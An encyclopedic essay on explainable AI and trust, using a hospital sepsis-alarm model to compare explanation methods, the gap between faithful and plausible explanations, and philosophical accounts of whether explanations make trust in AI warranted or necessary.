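# Trust and the purpose of explanations in explainable AI

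## Opaque models, explanations and the meaning of trust

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a field of research that tries to make the outputs or workings of AI systems understandable to people. It grew with machine learning, the practice of building a system by fitting it to data instead of writing its rules by hand, and became more pressing as banks, hospitals and courts began to use such systems in decisions about people. The most common reason researchers give for wanting explanations is that people who can see why a system produced an output will be more willing to trust it, or better able to judge whether they should. These are different aims, and much of the dispute over XAI comes from confusing them.

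### Why a model can be opaque to its makers

MYCIN, an early-1970s research prototype for diagnosing bloodstream infections, worked from rules that people had written. It could list the rules that had contributed to any diagnosis, so a doctor who disagreed could search the list for the rule at fault.

A neural network has no such list. It multiplies each input number by a weight, adds up the results, passes the sums through a simple function, and repeats this layer after layer until it produces an answer. A training program sets the weights. It compares the network's output on a past case with the known answer, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over many cases. Nobody chooses the weights, and a large network has millions or billions of them. The engineers know the procedure and can print out every number, but no single weight stands for fever or for age,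 and they cannot tell from the printout why one patient scored high. *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability* (Kästner, Langer and colleagues, 2021) describes opaque systems that "evade the understanding even of their programmers".

Secrecy is a different problem from opacity. A company may refuse to publish a scoring rule that anyone could easily follow, and publishing the rule would solve that problem. Publishing the weights of an opaque model would not make it any less opaque. Neural networks are not the only opaque models. A random forest is a collection of decision trees that vote, and a person can read any one of the trees but not the joint effect of a thousand. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) point out in *Why Should I Trust You?* that even a weighted sum is too hard to follow once hundreds or thousands of inputs contribute to it. Opacity is therefore a matter of degree, and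 it depends partly on who is examining the model.

### Four ways to explain one alarm

Suppose a hospital uses a model to warn of sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs and early treatment matters a great deal. Every hour, the model uses each patient's temperature, heart rate, blood tests and notes to calculate a risk score. A score above a set threshold sends an alarm to the nurse in charge. The alarm goes off for a woman recovering from surgery, and the nurse wants to know why.

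An interpretable model serves as its own explanation. A short decision tree might check for a temperature above 38.5 degrees, then a heart rate above 110, then an abnormal white cell count, and a nurse can follow the branches using the patient's chart. Longo, Brcic and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0*, note that developers in finance often use trees, partly for this reason, and that some scholars think opaque models perform only marginally better.

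An opaque model needs a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the fact. The best-known methods are feature attributions, which assign each input a share in the output. LIME, introduced by Ribeiro and colleagues, makes many altered copies of the patient's record and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, and the copies most like the original count most in the fit. The nurse sees the few largest weights, which might show that heart rate and lactate (a blood test) counted towards the alarm and normal blood pressure counted against it. SHAP uses a formula from game theory to average how much the score changes when an input is added to each possible combination of the others. For images such as chest X-rays, a saliency map colours the regions that most affected the output.

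All of these leave part of the interpretation to the reader. Longo and colleagues imagine a map that highlights a twenty-year-old's teeth as evidence for the label "young adult". The map does not show whether the model used the whiteness of the teeth or the fact that the person was smiling. A large weight on lactate is similarly ambiguous. The value may have been high, or it may have mattered only that a doctor was worried enough to order the test.

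A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. The Lamarr Institute's *Explanation good, all good?*, an article on informing consumers about AI, gives the example of a job applicant with nine years of experience whom a system rejected but would have accepted with ten. For the nurse, the counterfactual might be that the alarm would not have gone off if the patient's heart rate had been 96 instead of 118. This is a fact about the model, not a guide to treatment, because a drug that slowed the patient's heart would stop the alarm without treating the infection.

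The hospital might instead use a language model, a system trained to produce text, and have it write out its reasons along with the warning. These reasons would be easy to read, but they would also be output from the same opaque model, and the way it generates text does not guarantee that they describe the computation that produced the warning.

### When a convincing explanation is wrong

Fidelity, called faithfulness in work on language models, is how accurately an explanation describes what the model does. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a person. An explanation could have one without the other. Suppose the hospital's old records show that doctors nearly always ordered a blood culture, a test for bacteria in the blood, when they already suspected sepsis. A model fitted to those records can score well by treating the order itself as a sign of sepsis.

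The nurse would find a textbook explanation that lists fever, a racing heart and a raised white cell count convincing, even though the model would have raised the alarm for almost anyone with a blood culture on order. An explanation that listed only "blood culture ordered" would seem odd to her, but it would be accurate. It would also be far more useful, because it would show her that the alarm mostly reflects what her colleagues already suspect and will be of little help with patients nobody has thought to test. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a similar documented case, in which a patient's ID number correlated heavily with the outcome the model was supposed to predict. This would be hard to notice from the data and predictions alone, but easy to notice if the ID number appeared at the top of a list of reasons.

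Some loss of fidelity is the price of a readable explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that nothing short of the complete model is likely to describe it with complete accuracy, and they ask instead for local fidelity, meaning accuracy about cases close to the one at hand. Their method makes the bargain explicit. Out of a family of simple models it picks the one, g, that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

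where f is the opaque model, L measures how badly g matches f on cases near the patient x, πₓ fixes what counts as near, and Ω measures how complicated g is. If f is very irregular even close to x, the best simple g may still be a poor description. The developers can estimate how poor, by comparing g with the model's behaviour. The nurse at the bedside has only the explanation, and from that she can judge plausibility and nothing else.

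### Reliance, trust and trustworthiness

The nurse relies on the model when she acts on its output, say by calling a doctor because the alarm went off. She may do this with no confidence in the model, because hospital policy requires a response to every alarm. Reliance can go wrong when she follows a false alarm, which is over-reliance, or ignores a true one, which automation researchers call disuse.

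Trust is an attitude of the person using a model, while trustworthiness is a property of the model. Kästner and colleagues show that either can occur without the other. A judge may greatly trust a racist system for assessing defendants, and an elderly driver may distrust a navigation system that he knows is reliable. People can also misjudge whether to trust each other. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025) gives the example of Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for over twenty years without any medical qualification, and whose patients very likely believed she was a competent doctor.

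Writers do not quite agree on whether trustworthiness depends on who is doing the trusting. Durán and Pozzi treat it as intrinsic to the person or thing being trusted. For Kästner and colleagues, a system is trustworthy to a given person in a given context if it works properly there and the person would be justified if she came to believe that it does. They accept that, odd as it sounds, a new cancer detector can be trustworthy to the engineer who understands it but not to his oncologist friend, who has no insight into it. On their definition, a good explanation can make a system trustworthy to someone by supplying the justification she lacked. If trustworthiness is intrinsic, an explanation can show her that the system deserves trust, but it does not make the system trustworthy.

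Philosophers usually distinguish trust from mere reliance by what happens when things go wrong. A lamp that fails to light only disappoints its owner, but a friend who gives away a secret has betrayed a trust and owes an apology. Durán and Pozzi, who survey this literature, summarise the common analysis of trust as reliance plus an "extra factor", and philosophers disagree about what that factor is. Annette Baier, whose work in the 1980s helped open the modern debate, identified it as the goodwill of the person trusted. Karen Jones adds an expectation that this person will be favourably moved by the thought that someone is counting on her. Katherine Hawley argues instead that trusting people means relying on them to do what they have committed themselves to doing. Commitment seems to cover some cases that goodwill misses. For example, a patient can trust a surgeon who plainly dislikes him,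 because the surgeon has taken on the operation.

The sepsis model has no goodwill toward the patient and has made no commitments. If it misses a case, the nurse may well be angry, but her anger should be directed at the people who built it, bought it or failed to test it. On the extra-factor analysis, then, talk of trusting the model is either a figure of speech or shorthand for trusting those people, and Durán and Pozzi report that many philosophers firmly hold that trust in AI is a mistaken idea. Others drop the moral element and look for an account of trust that fits machines. *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* (Ferrario and Loi, 2022) uses the idea of "trust as anti-monitoring", which roughly means relying on a system without checking up on it.

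Psychologists who study trust in machines mostly use a thinner notion too. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (Visser, Peters and colleagues, 2023) traces it to a 1995 model of trust within organisations by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, which defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions whether or not one can monitor them. In that model, the other party's trustworthiness consists of ability, benevolence and integrity. Later definitions for automation keep the vulnerability and uncertainty but require only that a person expects the system to help her reach her goals. A nurse who ticks "I trust this system" on a questionnaire is probably reporting this kind of confidence, which is also the kind an explanation could plausibly affect. A list of weighted symptoms is evidence about whether the model works as it should, but not about the model's goodwill.

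### How explanation came to be a means to trust

Much of the argument's current form comes from the paper that introduced LIME. Ribeiro and colleagues start from the worry that people will not use a model or prediction they do not trust. They distinguish trusting a single prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model to behave reasonably once it is in use. To illustrate trust in a single prediction, they describe a model that predicts a patient has flu. LIME shows that sneezing and headache counted for the prediction and the absence of fatigue counted against it, and a doctor can use their knowledge of flu to accept or reject the result. To judge the whole model, a user looks at a set of explained predictions, which an algorithm selects to cover the most important features.

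The proposal is to use explanations to sort good predictions and models from bad ones, and in the paper's wolf-and-husky experiment they lowered trust. The researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier on twenty photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions, eight of them correct, to graduate students who had taken a machine learning course, and 10 of 27 trusted the model to work well in the real world. After the students saw explanations that highlighted the snow, only 3 of 27 trusted it, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible feature rose from 12 to 25. Although this was a small test of trained people on a fault planted to be visible, it shows that explanations can expose a model's fault and reduce misplaced trust in it.

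Elsewhere in the same paper, Ribeiro and colleagues shift the emphasis, calling explanation important for "getting humans to trust and use machine learning effectively", provided that the explanations are faithful and intelligible. Visser and colleagues object that this wording favours recognising correct predictions and neglects detecting wrong ones.

European policy also links explainability to trust. In 2019 an expert group set up by the European Commission published ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI. According to the Commission, the group followed them in July 2020 with a checklist that developers and deployers can use to assess themselves. Recital 27 of the EU's AI Act now lists seven principles of trustworthy AI. One is transparency, which includes "appropriate traceability and explainability", as quoted in Langenbucher's *Explainable AI as a Component of Building Trust*. Explainability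 is thus treated as part of what makes a system deserve trust, which leaves open whether anyone will trust it more.

In 2021, Kästner and colleagues named the stronger claim the explainability-trust hypothesis: "Explainability is a suitable means for facilitating trust in a stakeholder." (A stakeholder is anyone with an interest in the system, such as the nurse or her patient.) They collected a dozen quotations from the research literature that assume something like it, and another five from more careful authors, most of whom speak of "appropriate" trust. They named the hypothesis to dispute it, because several experiments had found that explanations left trust unchanged or reduced it.

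They take the reasoning behind the hypothesis to be that people have a reason to trust a system if they understand better how it reaches its outputs and the explanation of an output fits their idea of how a good decision should be made. An explanation that fits the reader's idea of a good decision is plausible, as the textbook list of symptoms was, but it gives the nurse a good reason to trust the model only if it is also accurate. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023), a review of the literature on AI ethics, found many papers that assumed explainability or transparency would "build trust" and few that discussed whether the explanations were accurate or reliable.

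## The view that explanations should make trust warranted

The claim that explanations are for trust can mean any of three things. The adoption claim is that explanations raise people's trust in a system and so get them to use it. The warrant claim is that explanations make trust warranted, meaning that people trust a system because it works and would trust it less if it worked less well. The necessity claim is that nobody can trust an opaque model without an explanation.

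On the sepsis ward, the same result could easily support one of these claims and count against another. If explanations led the nurses to answer every alarm, including false ones, that would support the adoption claim and count against the warrant claim. If the model were poor and explanations led the nurses to ignore it, that would support the warrant claim and count against the adoption claim. If nurses at another hospital confidently answered the alarms of a model that had never come with explanations, that would challenge the necessity claim.

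Writers on XAI often make more than one of these claims at once. Gilpin and colleagues, quoted in *Teaching Responsible Data Science* (2019), write: "In order for humans to trust black-box methods, we need explainability". This is the necessity claim, but the same sentence also lists gaining users' trust among the things an explainable model can do, which is closer to the adoption claim. Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, argues that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, and that designers should calibrate trust instead of maximising it. Philosophers still disagree about whether explanations are necessary for trust. Even if they are not, designers have to decide whether explanations should increase trust or make it depend on how good the model is.

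### The case for more trust

A useful system does no good if people don't use it. Suppose the sepsis model gives timely warning of 80 out of every 100 cases, but the nurses doubt it and act on only half of its true alarms. Forty patients who could have had early treatment do not get it. If an explanation persuaded the nurses to act on every alarm, those forty would benefit, even if the explanation described the model badly. Ferrario and Loi point out that alternatives to using medical AI, such as consulting another specialist or ordering more examinations, may be unfeasible or too expensive. They also describe low acceptance of medical AI in clinical practice.

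But this argument works only for a model that someone already knows to be good. If a hospital's model raised alarms almost at random, equally persuasive explanations would send nurses to patients who are well and keep them from patients who are sick. So the case for persuasion depends on evidence about the model's quality, and a hospital that has this evidence could show it to the nurses instead. A defender of the adoption claim might reply that busy people respond to explanations but not to test results. Ferrario and Loi concede that physicians may find it psychologically harder to accept evidence of reliability without an explanation. In that case an explanation may be useful encouragement, but the test results are still needed to justify it.

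Policy-makers and technology companies have diagnosed a "public trust deficit" in medical AI and set out to fix it. In *Before and beyond trust*, Kerasidou, Kerasidou and colleagues argue that trust is the wrong basis for the public's relationship with the technology, and that focusing on it is at best ineffective and at worst inappropriate.

### Lipton's complaint

*The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* (Lipton, 2017) opens with an invented researcher who says that doctors will not accept a bare diagnosis from a neural network and therefore need interpretable models. Lipton thinks the discomfort is justified but not a solid foundation for a research field. Researchers would first have to find out what exactly doctors will not accept, what they want instead, and whether any method could provide it. For example, if people affected by automated lending insisted that the decision-maker understand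 what a loan is, no explanation method could satisfy them, because a model fitted to past loans has no such understanding. Lipton also complains that researchers who repeatedly cite doctors' objections have rarely consulted doctors.

A year earlier, Lipton (2016) had similarly complained in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that many papers gave trust as the reason for wanting interpretable models without making clear what they meant by it. If trust is confidence that a model will perform well, then a sufficiently accurate model already warrants it and interpretability serves no purpose. If trust is a feeling of ease, people may feel more at ease with a model they understand even when understanding it doesn't help them.

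Lipton finds more promising meanings of trust in cases where a model's test score doesn't measure something people care about. A police force might trust a model to forecast crime accurately, but not to account for racial bias in the records it learned from, or for the effect of sending more officers to the same neighbourhoods because of its forecasts. Lipton suggests that people ask for interpretations when they have aims, such as legality or fairness, that are hard to express as a number to maximise.

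Trust might also mean being comfortable with handing over control, and then it matters which cases the model gets wrong. Two diagnostic models might each make ten mistakes in a hundred cases. If the first model's mistakes are all on cases that doctors would also get wrong, a hospital loses nothing by letting it decide, so the model deserves trust in this sense. If any doctor would have caught the second model's mistakes, it doesn't deserve this trust despite being equally accurate, and the hospital has good reason to keep a doctor watching.

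### Trust that a contract will hold

Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, try to supply the missing definition. They begin with vulnerability. A loan officer who uses an AI credit score is vulnerable because the applicant may default. She can trust the score only if she believes that a default could really happen and would be bad for her.

This is a problem for much research, because an experimenter who asks volunteers whether they trust a model on a trivial task is not measuring trust. Jacovi and colleagues illustrate the point with seven sets of texts that researchers use to test explanation methods. They roughly estimated how much effort each task would take a person and how much harm an error would do. Only two or three of the sets scored high enough on both. In one of these, the reader has to work out from a report of a clinical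 trial whether a treatment had a significant effect.

The next part of the definition is anticipation. On this account, the purpose of trusting someone is to predict how their behaviour will affect you when you cannot be certain of it. The loan officer wants to know what will happen if she goes by the score. She may trust the score and still be unable to predict this, and then her trust has not served its purpose.

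She also needs to know what to anticipate. Jacovi and colleagues answer this with a version of Hawley's commitment view of trust, in which all trust in AI is trust that the system will keep to some contract. A contract can be any behaviour that people find useful to count on, such as giving correct answers, protecting private data or not discriminating by race. They insist that anyone who discusses trust in a system should state the contract. They quote Robert Hoffman, who is sure that his word processor will handle simple documents well and equally sure that it will crash on long ones full of images, so how much he trusts it depends on the kind of document.

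The sepsis model cannot make commitments, so Jacovi and colleagues put the obligation on the developer. They still use the word "trust" for the user's attitude to the system, because people attribute intentions to AI even though it has none.

### A model no better than a coin

Jacovi and colleagues base their argument for contracts on a model that is right exactly half the time on a question with two possible answers. They argue that it is too quick to conclude that nobody should trust this model to be correct. They give no figures for the groups in their example, but some simple figures illustrate the argument.

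Suppose a lender's model predicts whether applicants will repay. It is right in 90% of cases in one group of applicants, and in 10% of cases in a second group of the same size. Its overall accuracy is

0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.50

A loan officer who knows only this total has no reason to consult the model, since a coin would do as well. Now suppose that she gets an explanation that shows which group each applicant belongs to, and that she knows how the model performs in each. She can follow the model in the group where it does well. In the group where it does badly, she can assume the opposite of whatever it predicts, because its answer there is wrong nine times out of ten. Her own accuracy is then

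0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.10) = 0.90

If reversing the model's answers seems reckless, she can assess those applicants herself. Her overall accuracy will be 80% if she is right about 70% of them.

The model is still right only half the time, but the loan officer can now tell when to believe it. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that "trust in model correctness" really refers to whether the user has access to the patterns that separate the model's correct answers from its mistakes, rather than to the model's overall performance. Distrust is as useful here as trust, because following the model in one group and reversing its answers in the other each give her 40 more correct decisions per hundred applicants than tossing a coin would.

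The loan officer benefits from knowing the model's accuracy in each group. She could get that from a table of test results without learning how the model reaches its decisions, so the example is limited evidence for the value of explanations. Jacovi and colleagues themselves note that calibrated probabilities can have the same effect. When probabilities are calibrated, answers given at 90% confidence are correct 90% of the time. A feature attribution that listed the applicant's income and debts would help only if she could tell from it that the model misjudges this kind of applicant.

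A developer who discovered the pattern could also reverse the model's answers for the second group and release the corrected model. It would be right 90% of the time, and the loan officer could follow it without any explanation. Explanations seem most useful when nobody has noticed the pattern in advance, or when the exceptions are too varied to list in a table.

### Warranted trust and warranted distrust

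On this account, a model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep that contract, and a user's trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a well-funded company that produces an accurate model with an attractive interface. A user who trusts the model because of the interface happens to be right, but her trust is unwarranted because she would still trust the model if it got worse and the interface stayed the same. They cite a 2018 study by Ghassemi and colleagues of clinical software, in which an interface could make doctors more confident in a tool without making them significantly more accurate.

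Based on this definition, researchers could test how much of people's trust is warranted by measuring it, secretly making the model better or worse, and then measuring it again. The more the trust changes in response, the more of it was warranted. A questionnaire that only measures how much people trust a system cannot distinguish warranted from unwarranted trust.

Ferrario and Loi point out that the definition leaves out how much trust is appropriate. Suppose a nurse acts on 100% of a model's alarms when 90% of them are true, and on 95% after the model deteriorates and only half are true. Her trust responded to the model's trustworthiness, so it is warranted to some extent, but she now relies on the model far too much. Calibrated trust would also require the right level of trust. Conversely, a nurse's trust could be at the right level without being warranted, if it matched the model's abilities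 only by coincidence.

Jacovi and colleagues distinguish two routes by which a trustworthy model can bring about warranted trust. One is intrinsic trust, which comes from the model's reasoning. The user has to understand how the model actually reaches its outputs, and this has to match her prior ideas about how it should. She need not follow every detail. For example, if she is sure that the number of commas in a text is irrelevant to a decision, learning that the model ignores commas may reassure her. But a person with no idea what good reasoning about a task would look like gains no intrinsic trust from an explanation, however simple the model. A layman may be able to read a small decision tree for a specialised medical problem and still have no grounds for judging it.

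Extrinsic trust comes from the model's behaviour. Sources of this trust include the opinion of an expert who has examined the model, the model's record in actual use, and its results on test cases. Test cases have the advantage that researchers can choose them to suit a particular contract, for instance by comparing the model's performance on large groups of people of different races. A user who relies on test results is trusting the evaluation, so she needs some reason to believe that the test cases resemble the ones she will meet.

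Explanations matter mainly for intrinsic trust, and Jacovi and colleagues suspect that this is why interest in XAI has grown. Expert opinion and test results are evidence from outside the model, whereas an explanation lets an ordinary user consider the model's reasoning. But an unfaithful explanation fails their first condition, and their second is only as reliable as the user's prior ideas. If a model has found a real warning sign that medicine does not yet recognise, an accurate explanation will make a well-trained doctor trust the model less. By the causal definition, her distrust is unwarranted, because it comes from a gap in medical knowledge and not from a weakness in the model.

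Jacovi and colleagues therefore revise the usual motto of XAI, that explanations should increase users' trust. In their version, explanations can make a system more trustworthy, increase trust in a trustworthy system, or increase distrust in an untrustworthy one, always with respect to a stated contract. A nurse who distrusts the sepsis model believes that it will fail her and takes steps to protect her patients, whereas a nurse who has never heard of it merely lacks trust in it. If explanations had raised the students' trust in the wolf-and-husky classifier instead of lowering it, the result would have supported the adoption claim but left the students worse off.

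### Trust as relying without checking

It is hard to say what the loan officer trusts when she uses the coin-like model. Jacovi and colleagues suggest that an explanation can make such a model more trustworthy by revealing the useful signals in its reasoning. Ferrario and Loi object that a user's ability to spot correct answers does not make the algorithm more accurate. At most, it makes her use of the algorithm more accurate. They find it unclear whether the thing to be trusted is then the AI itself or the AI as used by a particular person.

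Ferrario and Loi's own account starts from trust as anti-monitoring. In her 2002 Reith Lectures for the BBC, the philosopher Onora O'Neill warned that trying to restore public trust through ever tighter controls could damage it. Ferrario and Loi read her as assuming the anti-monitoring idea, since control expresses a lack of trust. Ferrario, Loi and Viganò had already used a related account in *Trust does not need to be human* (2020) to answer Joshua Hatherley, who argued that medical AI is not an appropriate object of trust if trust requires the motives that matter between people. Because their account is based on checking, it needs no assumption about the AI's motives.

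In this account, monitoring is anything a person does to find out whether the AI has done its job, such as asking a colleague or checking the quality of the data. Simple trust is a readiness to rely on the AI without monitoring it and without any belief about whether it is trustworthy. Reflective trust is only the belief that the AI is trustworthy. In paradigmatic trust, the person both believes the AI is trustworthy and relies on it without monitoring. Ferrario and Loi argue that explainability fosters trust only if explanations help to justify and cause the belief that the AI is trustworthy, and that belief leads the person to monitor the AI less.

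They describe four physicians to show how the belief and the monitoring can combine.

| | Monitors the AI little | Monitors the AI a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Has a justified and warranted belief that the AI is trustworthy** | Trained, technology-savvy physician: paradigmatic trust | Careful physician: reflective trust only |
| **Has no such belief** | Naive enthusiast: simple trust, or unwarranted paradigmatic trust | Sceptic: very little trust or none |

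The trained physician has used the AI many times, knows its typical errors and has discussed its internal logic with the engineers. The careful physician thinks the AI works as claimed as long as a skilled person watches for obvious errors. The enthusiast has heard good things from colleagues, or likes the interface. The sceptic started the job a few days ago and has never used the system, so checking everything is reasonable. An observer who recorded only how often each physician checked the AI could not tell the trained physician from the enthusiast.

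Ferrario and Loi then argue that explanations do not add to a physician's justified trust in the AI. Developers can establish an algorithm's reliability by testing, and an explanation of one output does not represent that reliability. An explanation can help the physician decide whether a suspicious output is an error, but this is a form of monitoring. If trust means relying with little monitoring, a physician who uses explanations this way is not trusting the AI more. Ferrario and Loi accept that some physicians may relax their monitoring once they have explanations, but claim that the explanations would not justify doing so.

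Ferrario and Loi consider the objection that checks can build trust over time. If a doctor studies the explanations for fifty outputs and they all seem sound, she has some reason to study the next fifty less closely. They reply that explanations can raise trust in future use only if developers have used them to find and fix faults, and only if independent tests then confirm that the model has improved. On this view, explanations contribute to trust only indirectly, and are not essential to it.

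This reply does not seem to answer the objection. Fifty sound explanations are evidence about the model even if nobody changes it, provided they are faithful and the doctor can recognise poor reasoning, though they may be weaker evidence than a large test. The reply also fits poorly with the trained physician in the table, who is entitled to monitor the AI less partly because he has learned about its internal logic.

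### What the patient trusts

Ferrario and Loi find a better role for explanations by changing who trusts what. A patient usually deals with a doctor who uses an AI, and she cares whether the two together reach the right diagnosis. They call the doctor and the AI together an "AI-user dyad".

Ferrario and Loi give the example of an experienced dermatologist who examines a skin lesion and disagrees with an AI about whether it is cancer. He hesitates to overrule the AI because it is, on average, more accurate than doctors with his experience. He then looks at a map of the pixels that contributed most to its prediction and sees that they lie far from the lesion. Those pixels are very unlikely to have anything to do with cancer, so he follows his own judgement. Because he monitored the AI closely and refused to trust it in this case, his patient has more reason to trust the dermatologist and the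 AI together. Ferrario and Loi accept the apparent paradox that the public can trust AI only if it can trust at least some users not to trust AI completely.

Ferrario and Loi argue that tests can establish the reliability of the finished AI without explanations. They say this in reply to the suggestion that a patient could trust the AI itself more after hearing that its developers had examined it with explanation methods. They add that it would be a mistake to prefer an explainable model tested on limited data to an opaque one that had succeeded in far more cases, and more varied ones. Pairs of doctors and AIs are harder to test, because data on how each pair performs is difficult to produce. Hospitals are also unlikely to show such data to patients, because it could disgrace individual doctors. Without it, a patient can treat her doctor's access to explanations as some indication that the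 pair is reliable.

How good an indication it is depends on what doctors do with the explanations. Suppose an AI makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases. A doctor with explanations corrects 30 of these but overrules 20 correct answers, which leaves the pair with 90 errors. If she overruled 40 correct answers, the pair would make 110 errors and patients would be better off with the AI alone. The dermatologist's story shows only one of the two possible mistakes. An unfaithful pixel map, or a faithful one that he misread, could just as well have led him to abandon a correct diagnosis. Ferrario and Loi present their conclusion as a plausible hypothesis and call for researchers to measure how reliable such pairs are.

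### Whether trust must mean less checking

The argument that explanations cannot add to a doctor's trust depends on treating monitoring as the opposite of trust. Ferrario (2025), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, keeps a connection between the two but makes it looser. He starts from reliance, which he defines as acting on the supposition that an AI will do what it is there to do. Trust is then a quantity that every case of reliance has to some degree, so no extra factor is needed to turn reliance into trust. On this account, a nurse trusts the model at least slightly even when answering its alarm only because hospital policy requires it, which many philosophers would deny.

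Ferrario thinks that people expect three things of their reliance on AI. It should be appropriate, so that they follow the system when it is right and their own judgement when it is wrong. It should be efficient and not waste their time or effort. And it should be calibrated, which means that they rely on the system because of its actual abilities. He introduces trust to explain efficiency.

His example is Bob, a lung specialist who uses an AI to look for COVID-19 in X-rays. Bob and his colleagues all follow the AI when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. But Bob also reads the system's documentation, interrupts other doctors for second opinions and has had an engineer build him a special interface, because "you can never be too sure". His results are the same as his colleagues' but take much more time and effort, and it seems natural to say he trusts the AI less than they do.

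So far this is the view that trust means less monitoring. Ferrario then adds a further factor, which he takes from a mathematical model by Loi, Ferrario and Viganò. A person's trust decreases with the amount of monitoring, but it increases with the net gain she expects from relying on the system, and that depends on how confident she is that the system will succeed. Suppose that a correct prediction is worth 10 to Bob and an incorrect one costs him 20. If p is his confidence that the AI is right, his expected gain is

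10p − 20(1 − p)

This comes to 4 when p is 0.8 and 8.5 when p is 0.95. Suppose the hospital requires Bob to run the same checks on every case, whatever he thinks of the AI. His monitoring cannot fall below that level, but his trust still rises as his confidence rises from 0.8 to 0.95. The amount of checking a person does is therefore a poor measure of their trust when the checking is required. For example, pilots who trust their aircraft still go through a checklist before every flight.

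If both the gain and the loss double while Bob's confidence stays the same, his expected gain doubles, so the formula implies that he trusts the AI more. Yet most people would expect him to become more cautious when more is at stake. He might respond by checking more, which would lower his trust again, but the formula still seems to conflate how much Bob trusts the AI with how much he stands to gain from it. The part of the account about explanations needs only his confidence. Ferrario acknowledges that researchers have yet to validate the quantitative model systematically.

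On the revised account, monitoring an AI system can lead to more trust in it later, even if nobody has improved the model. The 2022 paper ruled this out. When Bob opens his special interface, he spends time on monitoring, so he trusts the system less in that case than he otherwise would have. But Ferrario says that what Bob learns may later justify relying on the system with less monitoring or none, and so with more trust. Bob's interface shows technical specifications, but Ferrario applies the same reasoning to explanations. He proposes a study in which doctors repeatedly use either a standard AI or one that also gives counterfactual explanations in ordinary language. The explanations might lower trust at first, while the doctors spend time exploring them, but lead to more appropriate reliance and more trust later.

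If the doctors with explanations checked less, that alone would not show that their trust was warranted, because they might have grown used to explanations that sounded reasonable. The researchers would also need to change the quality of the model partway through, as Jacovi and colleagues recommend. Doctors whose trust was warranted would start checking more when the model got worse. Ferrario likewise suggests altering the properties that make a system trustworthy and measuring how people's reliance changes.

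## Whether trust in AI requires explanations

The necessity claim, that nobody can trust an opaque model without an explanation, has influential supporters. Shen quotes Google's best practices for AI, which call interpretability "crucial" for trusting AI systems. In 2024 the Australian government recommended explainability for its own uses of AI, partly because it thought low public trust was hindering adoption, according to ABC's *AI, reliability and trust* (2025), a radio interview with the philosopher Sam Baron.

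The claim that trust in AI requires explanations is false as a description of what people do. The physician whom Ferrario and Loi call a naive enthusiast, for example, trusts a model because his colleagues liked it. Philosophers who defend the claim mean that trusting an opaque model without an explanation is a mistake, because nobody has good enough reason to do so.

### Why reliability might not be enough

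*Transparency and the Black Box Problem* (von Eschenbach, 2021) offers a detailed defence based on the distinction between trust and mere reliance. Trust makes a person vulnerable, so she needs to believe that the other party will act competently and on her behalf.

Suppose a client who cares a great deal about climate change gives her savings to a broker. The broker knows her views but invests the money in coal, and it earns a good return. He was competent and he did not steal from her, yet she could justifiably feel betrayed by the way he made the money. Von Eschenbach concludes that in moral matters how and why someone does a task count as much as whether they do it well. The argument can be set out like this:

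1. To judge someone trustworthy, a person needs good reason to believe that they are competent and that they will act on her behalf.
2. Acting on her behalf includes doing the task in a way, and for reasons, that fit her interests and values.
3. She cannot have good reason to believe this without some insight into how and why they do the task.
4. An opaque system gives her no such insight.
5. So she may judge the system to be reliable, but not trustworthy.

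Von Eschenbach applies this argument to Deep Patient, a neural network that researchers used on twelve years of medical records from 700,000 patients. It predicted diseases such as diabetes, schizophrenia and cancer better than simpler algorithms or people. But the researchers could not tell a patient which factors had contributed to the prediction about her. By this argument, she might reasonably rely on the prediction, but it would not be fitting for her to trust it.

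The argument requires only the reason for a particular decision, not a complete account of the system. A scan of the broker's brain would not tell the client what she wants to know, and a patient can trust her doctor without studying the biology of her disease. Von Eschenbach doubts that XAI can give most people even the reason for a decision. A simplified model may misrepresent the original, and then it is unclear whether the explanation gives anyone a reason to trust the original or only the simplified version. People who cannot understand the explanations have to trust experts who can. Von Eschenbach therefore recommends making the whole arrangement of people and technology worthy of trust. For example, a patient trusts her doctor, who trusts a technician, who can presumably understand the explanations.

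The third premise looks too strong. Von Eschenbach's own example of a system that works in the wrong way is COMPAS, a commercial tool that several American courts have used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get higher risk scores, after allowing for earlier crimes, later crimes, age and gender. This supports the premise that accuracy is not all that matters, since courts also owe defendants equal treatment. But ProPublica found the disparity by comparing scores with defendants' records, without an explanation of how the tool worked, so some faults in how a system treats people can be seen in its outputs. The premise is more plausible for individual cases, because such a comparison reveals much less about why a particular defendant got a high score.

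### Baron's reply

Baron (2025), in *Trust, Explainability and AI*, accepts that some kinds of trust need explanations but denies that they are the kinds people should have in AI. The argument has three premises:

1. For some notions of trust, explainability is plausibly a necessary condition.
2. Those notions of trust are not appropriate for AI.
3. For the notions of trust that are appropriate for AI, explainability is not a necessary condition.

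Baron distinguishes seven notions of trust, some moderate and some strong, and concludes that explainability is not necessary for any kind of trust that matters in AI.

He first considered plain reliance, such as a doctor relying on an AI for diagnoses. She needs to know how often it is right, and whether it is still right when the patients are Australian instead of American. Researchers can measure both without looking inside the system, by comparing its diagnoses with the diseases people turn out to have.

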